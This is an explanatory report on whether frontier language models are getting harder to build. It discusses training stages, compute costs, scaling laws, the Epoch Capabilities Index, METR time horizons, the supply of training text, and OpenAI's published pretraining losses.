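# Whether new frontier language models are getting harder to build

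## What "harder to build" means and how a frontier model is made

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. With further training it can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on request. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the best available when it is released. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are examples from late 2026.

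Up to about 2024, developers improved frontier models mainly by training larger ones on more text. Since then they have relied more on reinforcement learning (training in which a model's attempts are scored), on extra computation while a model works out an answer, on images and audio, and on software that lets a model act as an agent, taking a series of steps towards a goal. This change alone doesn't show that the old approach had stopped yielding improvements or that every generation is now harder to build than the last, since a company will also adopt a new method when it is cheap and works. "Harder" could mean needing more money, computation, time or research effort, or it could mean getting less improvement from the same resources, and one of these can change without the others.

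### From raw text to a working agent

Developers start by gathering text from web crawls, books and code. They remove menus, boilerplate and duplicates, and give extra weight to sources they trust. They measure this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), modern collections contain trillions of tokens. Even SmolLM3, a small open model, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens, in three stages with changing proportions of web text, mathematics and code.

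Pretraining comes next. The model begins as a network of parameters, which are adjustable numbers with random starting values. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This process takes months for a large commercial model, and van Duijn and colleagues describe training at this scale as notoriously unstable, with sudden jumps in error. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant.

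Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) remark in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that it is typically feasible to train such large models only once. If a team chose the wrong model size or amount of data, it has already spent the computation. Teams therefore train many small models first and extrapolate from them to the large one. Those experiments are also part of the cost of building the model.

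Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers first fine-tune it on worked examples of instructions, reasoning steps and tool calls. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts at a task, a scorer grades them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For tone and good behaviour, the scorer is often a second model trained to imitate human preferences. For mathematics and code, it can be an ordinary program that checks the result, for example by testing whether the code compiles. In one common variant, the model writes several answers to the same question and the algorithm rewards each one based on how it compares with the others.

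The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the finished model. It composes the model's prompts, calls outside tools, keeps track of progress and runs the loop in which the model acts and observes the result. Developers can improve the scaffold separately from the model, but they often change both at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it also updated the harness of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI reports that the two together completed tasks on Mind2Web, a test of computer use, 1.9 times faster than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol set-up, but we can't tell from this figure how much of the speedup came from the new model.

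The last stage is use, which engineers call inference. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and every token costs computation.

Specialists disagree about which stage matters most. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that pretraining equips the model with knowledge, post-training gives access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts more weight on pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he describes the other methods as mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Van Duijn and colleagues call the relative importance of pretraining and post-training an open question. The disagreement matters here because a developer who runs into trouble at one stage can move money to another, so evidence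 that one stage has become more expensive is only weak evidence that models are getting harder to build overall.

### Costs paid once and costs paid at every use

The unit for computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. A rule of thumb gives the total for a training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the computation in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models send each token through only a few of many "expert" sub-networks. For those models, N should be the number of parameters that each token passes through.

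Hoffmann and colleagues' model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP per training run, many of them far less. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 170 times as much compute as Chinchilla's.

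A developer pays for pretraining once per base model, however many people use it. Reinforcement learning is also a one-time cost, but the 6ND rule underestimates its compute because it leaves out what the model uses to generate its attempts, including those that training then discourages. Data and scaffolds are one-time costs too, and a developer can reuse much of both for the next model.

Once a model with N parameters is trained, producing a token takes only the prediction step, about 2N FLOP, but the developer or the customer pays for that step every time. The online textbook chapter *Scaling Laws* compares this with the compute used in training. Training on D tokens takes 6ND FLOP and serving T tokens takes 2NT, so the two are equal when T is three times D. Chinchilla would have reached that point after serving 4.2 trillion tokens.

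If running a model will account for most of its total cost, a developer can save money by training a smaller model for longer than would be best for training alone. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter compared with Chinchilla's 20. By the 6ND rule, this took about a fifth more computation than training Chinchilla, but the model needs roughly a ninth as much computation to produce each token. Some of the growth in training computation is therefore an investment in making models cheaper to run, and counting all of it as rising difficulty would overstate how much harder models are getting to build.

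How much a customer pays also depends on how long the model works. *GPT-6 Astra*, a results page from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists the model at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million tokens written. On the firm's own test tasks, the average cost per task ranged from $1.42 for the "Low" variant to $6.24 for the most expensive one. Improving a model by letting it write more adds little to the cost of developing it but makes it much more expensive to use.

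### Loss and perplexity

Developers judge pretraining by its loss, the model's average error in predicting each token of a large text that it did not see in training. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate" as the fourth. A probability of 0.25 gives an error of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69.

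Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is why researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity". Lower values are better for both. A loss of 1.39 is a perplexity of 4, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Pretraining loss depends on the test text and on how a developer splits text into tokens, so different companies' losses are not directly comparable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that it also does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. He still calls it an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

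### The scaling law and its shrinking gains

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) first described how a language model's loss falls with scale, using power laws in model size, data and computation. For ten times the computation, it recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data, which turned out to be the wrong balance. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the error partly to the schedule for shrinking the size of each adjustment during training, which the earlier team had not matched to the length of each run. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same computation as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, and outperformed it on a wide range of tasks.

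From those 400 models Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of data. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The shape of the curve matters more than these constants, which come from one team's data and methods in 2022 and are not a sound basis for predicting the loss of a 2026 model.

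Take Chinchilla as the starting point. The formula gives a loss of 1.94, of which 1.69 is out of reach and 0.25 is still removable. Now multiply the computation by ten and split the increase evenly, so that size and data each grow by the square root of ten, about 3.2. The size penalty falls by 32% and the data penalty by 28%. Together that takes away about 30% of the removable loss. Repeating the step gives this series:

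| Computation, relative to Chinchilla | Loss | Removable loss left | Drop from the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.937 | 0.247 | – |
| 10 | 1.865 | 0.175 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 1.814 | 0.124 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 1.778 | 0.088 | 0.036 |

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) derives the general rule that, with the best split between model size and data, the removable loss falls in proportion to C raised to the power −αβ/(α+β). With these constants, the exponent is about −0.15, so halving the removable loss takes roughly 90 times the computation.

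Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the constants in the 2022 formula fitted it poorly. Those constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla. The errors came from rounding and from a fitting program that stopped too early. The new fit has α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, and brings the ratio back to about 20. With these values, ten times the computation removes 34% of the removable loss, and halving that loss takes about 50 times the computation. A second check, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), confirmed that the original error margins were far too narrow, but also confirmed the main finding that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion.

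The scaling law already predicts diminishing returns, so a developer who uses ten times as much computation and sees a smaller drop in loss than last time has not hit a new obstacle. A result is evidence of growing difficulty only if it falls short of what the law predicts for that much computation or of the pace of earlier generations.

Those two standards can give different answers. The law describes a fixed way of training, so a better method can do better than it predicts, as when Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with no extra computation. Progress can also slow while the law still holds, because budgets stop growing as fast. It can speed up too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did in 2022–2025.

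A small drop in loss may also make a model much more useful. The law predicts loss, but not whether a model can fix a software bug. To forecast Llama 3's test scores, Meta's engineers had to fit a second curve from loss to score. Some researchers have reported abilities that appear suddenly at a certain scale, while others have replied that the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and disappear under smoother measures. Either way, smaller improvements in loss need not mean smaller gains in usefulness.

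### Four measures of difficulty

Four quantities make the question precise enough to answer.

*Spending per generation* is everything a developer spends to get from one frontier model to the next, including experiments and failed runs as well as the final training run. *Spending per unit of capability gained* is that sum divided by the improvement. *Cost to match a fixed level* is the cost, at a later date, of reaching a capability that an earlier model had. It can be measured for building a model or for running one, and the results may differ. *Time and failed runs between generations* covers difficulty that spending doesn't capture well, such as months of delay or a large model trained and then abandoned.

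An example with invented numbers shows how they can differ. Suppose a company releases a new model every year, and each scores ten points higher than the last on some test.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the new model | $100 million | $300 million | $900 million |
| Score | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Spending per point gained | $10 million | $30 million | $90 million |
| Cost that year of building a model that scores 50 | $100 million | $30 million | $9 million |
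| Months since the previous model | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Spending per generation has gone up ninefold, while the cost of matching the Year 1 model has fallen by more than nine-tenths. Each year, better methods and cheaper hardware make a dollar go about 3.3 times further, and the company also triples its spending, so its effective computation grows tenfold per generation. The company uses the savings to build a stronger model rather than to spend less. A reader would therefore conclude from the first row alone that models are getting much harder to build, and from the fourth alone that they are getting much easier.

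None of the measures is reliable on its own. Spending per generation reflects what investors will fund as well as what the task requires. Spending per point depends on the test's scale. If the Year 3 model had scored 100 instead of 70, its cost per point would have been $22.5 million, lower than the year before. A test whose points get harder to earn towards the top can make a jump in ability like that look small. The cost of matching a fixed level makes frontier models look easier to build than they are, because followers have help the leader lacked. They know the result is possible, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation.

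Release dates are also an imperfect measure of the pace of development, because they depend on what a company calls a new generation and when it chooses to sell it. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's published data include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that it had not released by early December. Failed runs are even harder to count, since a developer has little reason to announce them.

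## How fast model capability has risen

Calculating spending per unit of capability requires a measure of capability, and no single test provides one for long. Most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning the best models answer nearly every question correctly and their scores no longer distinguish them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to link many tests into one scale that stays useful after individual tests saturate.

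### One scale from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is produced by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress. It gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, chosen to best fit the models' actual benchmark results. It can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link their benchmarks, either directly or through further benchmarks.

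Epoch AI spells out the mathematics for a smaller index of the same family, built only from mathematics tests. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

P = σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, the chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above.

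Each extra unit on the scale multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. An increase that raises a model's chance of success from 50% to 73% on one question raises it from 10% to 23% on a harder one, but only from 95% to 98% on an easy one. Once every model scores above 95% on a benchmark, scores on it therefore barely rise, while the scale keeps rising because scores on harder benchmarks are still improving.

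The units of ability are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, released in August 2025. One ECI point is a twentieth of the difference between them. The scale has no meaningful zero, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. The equal spacing of the points also depends on the choice of a logistic curve. A different curve could stretch or compress the top of the scale, and a trend that is straight on the current scale would then bend.

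The overall score also averages over different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind overall but scored 167 for software engineering, so which model was better depended on the task.

### The change of pace in 2024

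Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 points a year in the two years before. Epoch AI warns that scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain.

A later analysis by Epoch AI, with scores up to August 2026, groups the record-setting models by type instead of by date. Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, have raised the record by 14 points a year since the first of them appeared in September 2024. The rate for the older type is 6 points a year. The trend line for reasoning models also started almost five points above the other in September 2024, so there was a one-off jump as well as a faster rise.

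The table compares some of the record-setting reasoning models with the 14-point trend. Epoch AI fitted the trend only to models released up to June 2026, so the last two trend values are extrapolated. The last two scores come from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI score | Trend at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 137 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141 |
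| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 155 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 | 160 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 168 |

Claude Fable 5.2 is about six points above the trend line, or five months ahead of schedule. By Epoch AI's method, nine out of ten new records at that date should fall between about 164 and 174, and Fable 5.2 is at the very top of that range. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released a few days later, roughly tied with it. Some of the lead over the trend may not be real, because recent scores can move by three points, which is more than two months of progress. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had 166 in Lee's analysis and 169 in November.

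The evidence for the 2024 change is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the ECI alone. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight possible curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the earlier models and checked how well the curve predicted the next six months. On three measures out of four, a single straight line predicted badly, and the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for each type of model. Several curves that bend steadily upwards did nearly as well, so it is unclear from the data whether progress had shifted once or was still speeding up.

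The fourth measure, based on the coding test WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change in pace. Still, the three measures that did speed up draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

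### Measuring tasks by human working time

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes an average of their successful times as the length of each task. The model attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

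GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This measures how long the tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 can work on its own, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who already knows the code would often need less time.

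Horizons have grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Epoch AI's analysis dates the change to October 2024 and puts the speed-up at 40%. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months by November 2026. That pace multiplies the horizon by about 10 in a year, compared with about 3.3 at the long-run rate.

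The pace surprised people close to the work. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Within weeks its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. According to Faisal, by November models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

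Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, METR had often guessed how long those tasks take humans rather than measuring it, and the best models were already solving most of the test. In May 2026 METR added a notice that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that the skills that matter for AI research are growing fast and have become harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The longer tasks again make it hard to measure how long humans take, since timing several experts on a month-long project takes months of skilled labour before any model has tried it. The open-ended tasks are hard to score because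 a program can't do it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

### Paid freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives some idea of progress outside the checkable fields, because it relies on human judgement from the start and isn't limited to code. Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, when the index was introduced, the best agent managed 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at a high effort setting, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude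 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

In Anthropic's table, GPT-6 Astra scores about 21%, half of Fable 5.2's 41.3%, although the two are only five ECI points apart. A small gap on a general scale can therefore accompany a large difference in how much finished work a client would accept. Even so, Fable 5.2 fell short on most of the projects. Hong tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on the institute's own office tasks and found that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

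### One speed-up per company, or a continuing one

By late 2026 the debate had moved from whether progress had sped up in 2024 to whether it was speeding up again. In October 2026 METR investigated how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic and found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities in general were rising roughly twice as fast as before, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research was probably behind most of the increase.

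If better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, the acceleration could compound. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation on that assumption implies superintelligence within a year. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is progress, plausibly due to AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

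In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looks at the same period company by company and finds a less dramatic speed-up. On this account, the industry's speed-up in 2024 was OpenAI's. OpenAI's trend line on the ECI became about twice as steep when it introduced reasoning models, and OpenAI then led for long enough that its line and the industry's were nearly the same. Anthropic's line didn't steepen until late 2025, when its slope also roughly doubled. Its earlier slope had been slightly steeper than OpenAI's, so Anthropic caught up and took the lead. Each company has therefore sped up once, and the frontier is not moving at four times its old pace. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may simply have come from the same change in training, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, made a year later.

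A rough check against Epoch AI's September data supports much of this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI's best score rose by about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 16 or 17 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, too small a change to suggest a second break in the trend.

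Epoch AI, however, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, as Anthropic's first reasoning model. It scored 7.5 points above the company's previous best, released four months earlier. If that was Anthropic's move to reasoning, something else must explain the steeper rise in scores from late 2025. nostalgebraist could reply that only *large-scale* reinforcement learning counts, and that Anthropic may have started small. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how much Anthropic spent on each kind of training.

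OpenAI's latest models also leave it unclear whether progress has sped up a second time. Scores rose from 162 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April to about 174 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, a rate of more than 21 points a year, which looks like a speed-up. But GPT-6 Astra's score shifted by three points, and the whole top of the scale may have moved with it. Subtracting those points gives a rate of about 16 points a year, much the same as before.

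METR had access to better evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew the published chart and found that it fits a one-time jump when Anthropic moved to its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. That is still an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's headline figure.

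These interpretations largely agree about the past year and differ mainly about the next. If a new training method sped up each company's progress once, scores should keep rising in a straight line at the higher rate. If advances in AI are speeding up AI research, the line should keep getting steeper. About a year of scores since the break in Anthropic's trend is too little to tell a new straight line from the start of a curve. Epoch AI's tools are not much help yet because, as it notes, its work on detecting accelerations looked for a single break point, whereas a real acceleration might be more continuous.

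### How far to trust the measures

Test designers try to choose tasks that current models can partly do, since a test that every model passes or fails can't rank them. This makes early gains on a new benchmark look fast. Developers then train on similar tasks, which speeds up the gains further without improving other skills as much. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's 2025 results depended on just 14 prompts, and that a company could improve its score by training on their topics, even inadvertently, because the topics are public. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that the tasks are unrealistic.

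The human times are uncertain too, but this affects the individual horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the errors in human times included. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon might really be five hours or 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change how fast they grow. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a bias that grows with task length, which would arise if METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks. The trend also held when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, with the new horizons generally falling within the old margins of error.

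However, doubling the time a task takes humans does not always add the same amount of difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This easier stretch can't explain the recent growth, because frontier models had passed 30 minutes well before 2026. If anything, it makes progress in the earlier, slower period look faster than it was.

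A horizon of a working week refers to a week of tidy, self-contained, checkable work, and the most serious doubt is whether the horizons also hold for ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons converted from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's horizons are estimates rather than METR measurements, and the companies' internal tasks may include some that nobody could do as asked. But method alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and METR has found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

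### Looking for a slowdown

In mid-August 2026, the ECI record was two points below the trend, which could have been read as a slowdown. GPT-5.5 Pro had set a record in late April, Claude Fable 5 had beaten it by less than a point in June, and no model released since then had scored higher. By November, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had more than made up the difference. New records come at uneven intervals, so a quiet summer or one very strong autumn is only weak evidence that the pace has changed.

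Naam's figures are the best remaining candidate for evidence of a slowdown. They show that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. But the horizon still grew, and four months of data can't establish that it grew more slowly than before. Models did poorly on the open-ended tasks in METR's November update, but there is no earlier series to compare the results with, so progress on such tasks could be slow without anyone having measured it.

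No measure with several years of data shows capability growth slowing. Capability rose faster in 2025 and 2026 than in 2023 on both the ECI and METR's time horizons. Scores on WeirdML V2, the exception in Epoch AI's comparison, rose at a steady pace.

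## Whether pretraining still pays

Language models can keep getting more capable while progress in one stage of training stalls. Late in 2024, many people in the industry concluded that pretraining was stalling, and for about a year they had good reason to think so.

### Orion and the reports of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some OpenAI employees said it wasn't reliably better than GPT-4 at coding. A few days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI* reported that Google's new version of Gemini was falling short of the company's expectations, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus scored higher than the previous Opus, but by less than its size and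 cost should have produced. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* estimates that it was about five times the size of GPT-4o, then the company's standard model. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, but the company's small reasoning models did better than it at mathematics and programming. That July, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers.

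GPT-4.5 was a poor product at its price, but it is weaker evidence about pretraining, because the models that beat it had gone through an additional stage of training.

### The argument from diminishing returns

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who used to run the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that adding training computation no longer reliably improves performance. Small recent models often beat much larger old ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, outperforms Falcon 180B, which came out seven months earlier and has more than 20 times as many parameters. Hooker also points out that scaling laws predict loss far better than they predict what a model can do.

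The gap between Falcon and Llama 3 8B is smaller in computation than in size. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion, so by the 6ND rule Falcon took about five times as much computation. A fivefold reduction in seven months is still large, and it means that a given level of performance soon takes less computation to reach. But larger training runs may also benefit developers who use the newer methods, and Meta's larger Llama 3 models were better than the 8B model.

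Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson (2025) draw the stronger conclusion in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that developers with small budgets will end up with models nearly as good as the leaders'. This follows from the shape of the loss curve. With the 2022 constants, a company that uses 100 times Chinchilla's computation gets a loss 0.123 lower than one that uses the same amount as Chinchilla. If both then multiply their computation by ten, the gap shrinks to 0.087. Even if the leader's budget grows faster, the gap can never be larger than the follower's removable loss, which falls towards zero as long as the follower's budget keeps growing.

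The argument works only if a small gap in loss means a small gap in ability. Gundlach and colleagues defend this assumption with benchmark data and theory, but if some valuable ability appears only below a certain loss, the first company to reach that loss could have the ability alone for a long time. They also assume that everyone is predicting the same fixed kind of text, and their conclusion concerns raw computation, so a leader with better data or a secret method could stay ahead.

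### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repeated use. The true figure could be three times larger or smaller. The paper projects that developers will use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

How soon a developer runs out of text depends on how it divides its computation between model size and data. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 270 times the 10²⁶ that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. But *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates that frontier models use up to 100 times Chinchilla's ratio because developers want small models that are cheap to run. At 2,000 tokens per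 parameter, the same text would suit a model of only 150 billion parameters, and the developer would run out at 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A company that runs short of text could still train a larger model on the text it has, but each use of that model would cost more. A shortage of text is therefore likely to raise running costs well before it stops progress.

The supply matters more because better data seems to have driven much of pretraining's progress. Patel and Han trained small models with different combinations of publicly known training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as using 12.0 times the computation, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as using 3.7 times the computation. The two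 gains were mostly independent. The 2019 collection held about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections draw on the whole web, and their makers train a classifier to pick out text that will improve a model.

Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and they suspect that careful text selection matters less at full scale. A large model can absorb junk text that a small one has little room for. Strict filtering would also leave so little text that a large model would train on it dozens of times, which works worse than training on more text of lower quality. They also think new model designs have helped mainly by keeping very large runs from breaking down, a benefit that can't show up in small experiments.

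The experiment didn't cover synthetic data, the model-written text that the big developers widely use in training. Patel and Han have no particular reason to think it fails, but if it can't replace human text, they expect the main source of pretraining gains to stall.

### OpenAI's published losses

For two years outsiders argued about all this without seeing a single loss curve from a leading developer. Then, on 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI base models and one unreleased model. OpenAI had measured all of them on held-out text from its own program code. The Japanese news site behind 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026) lists the values:

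| Date | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.902 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 and 5.1 | 0.893 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex and 5.4 | 0.871 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 |
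| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 |
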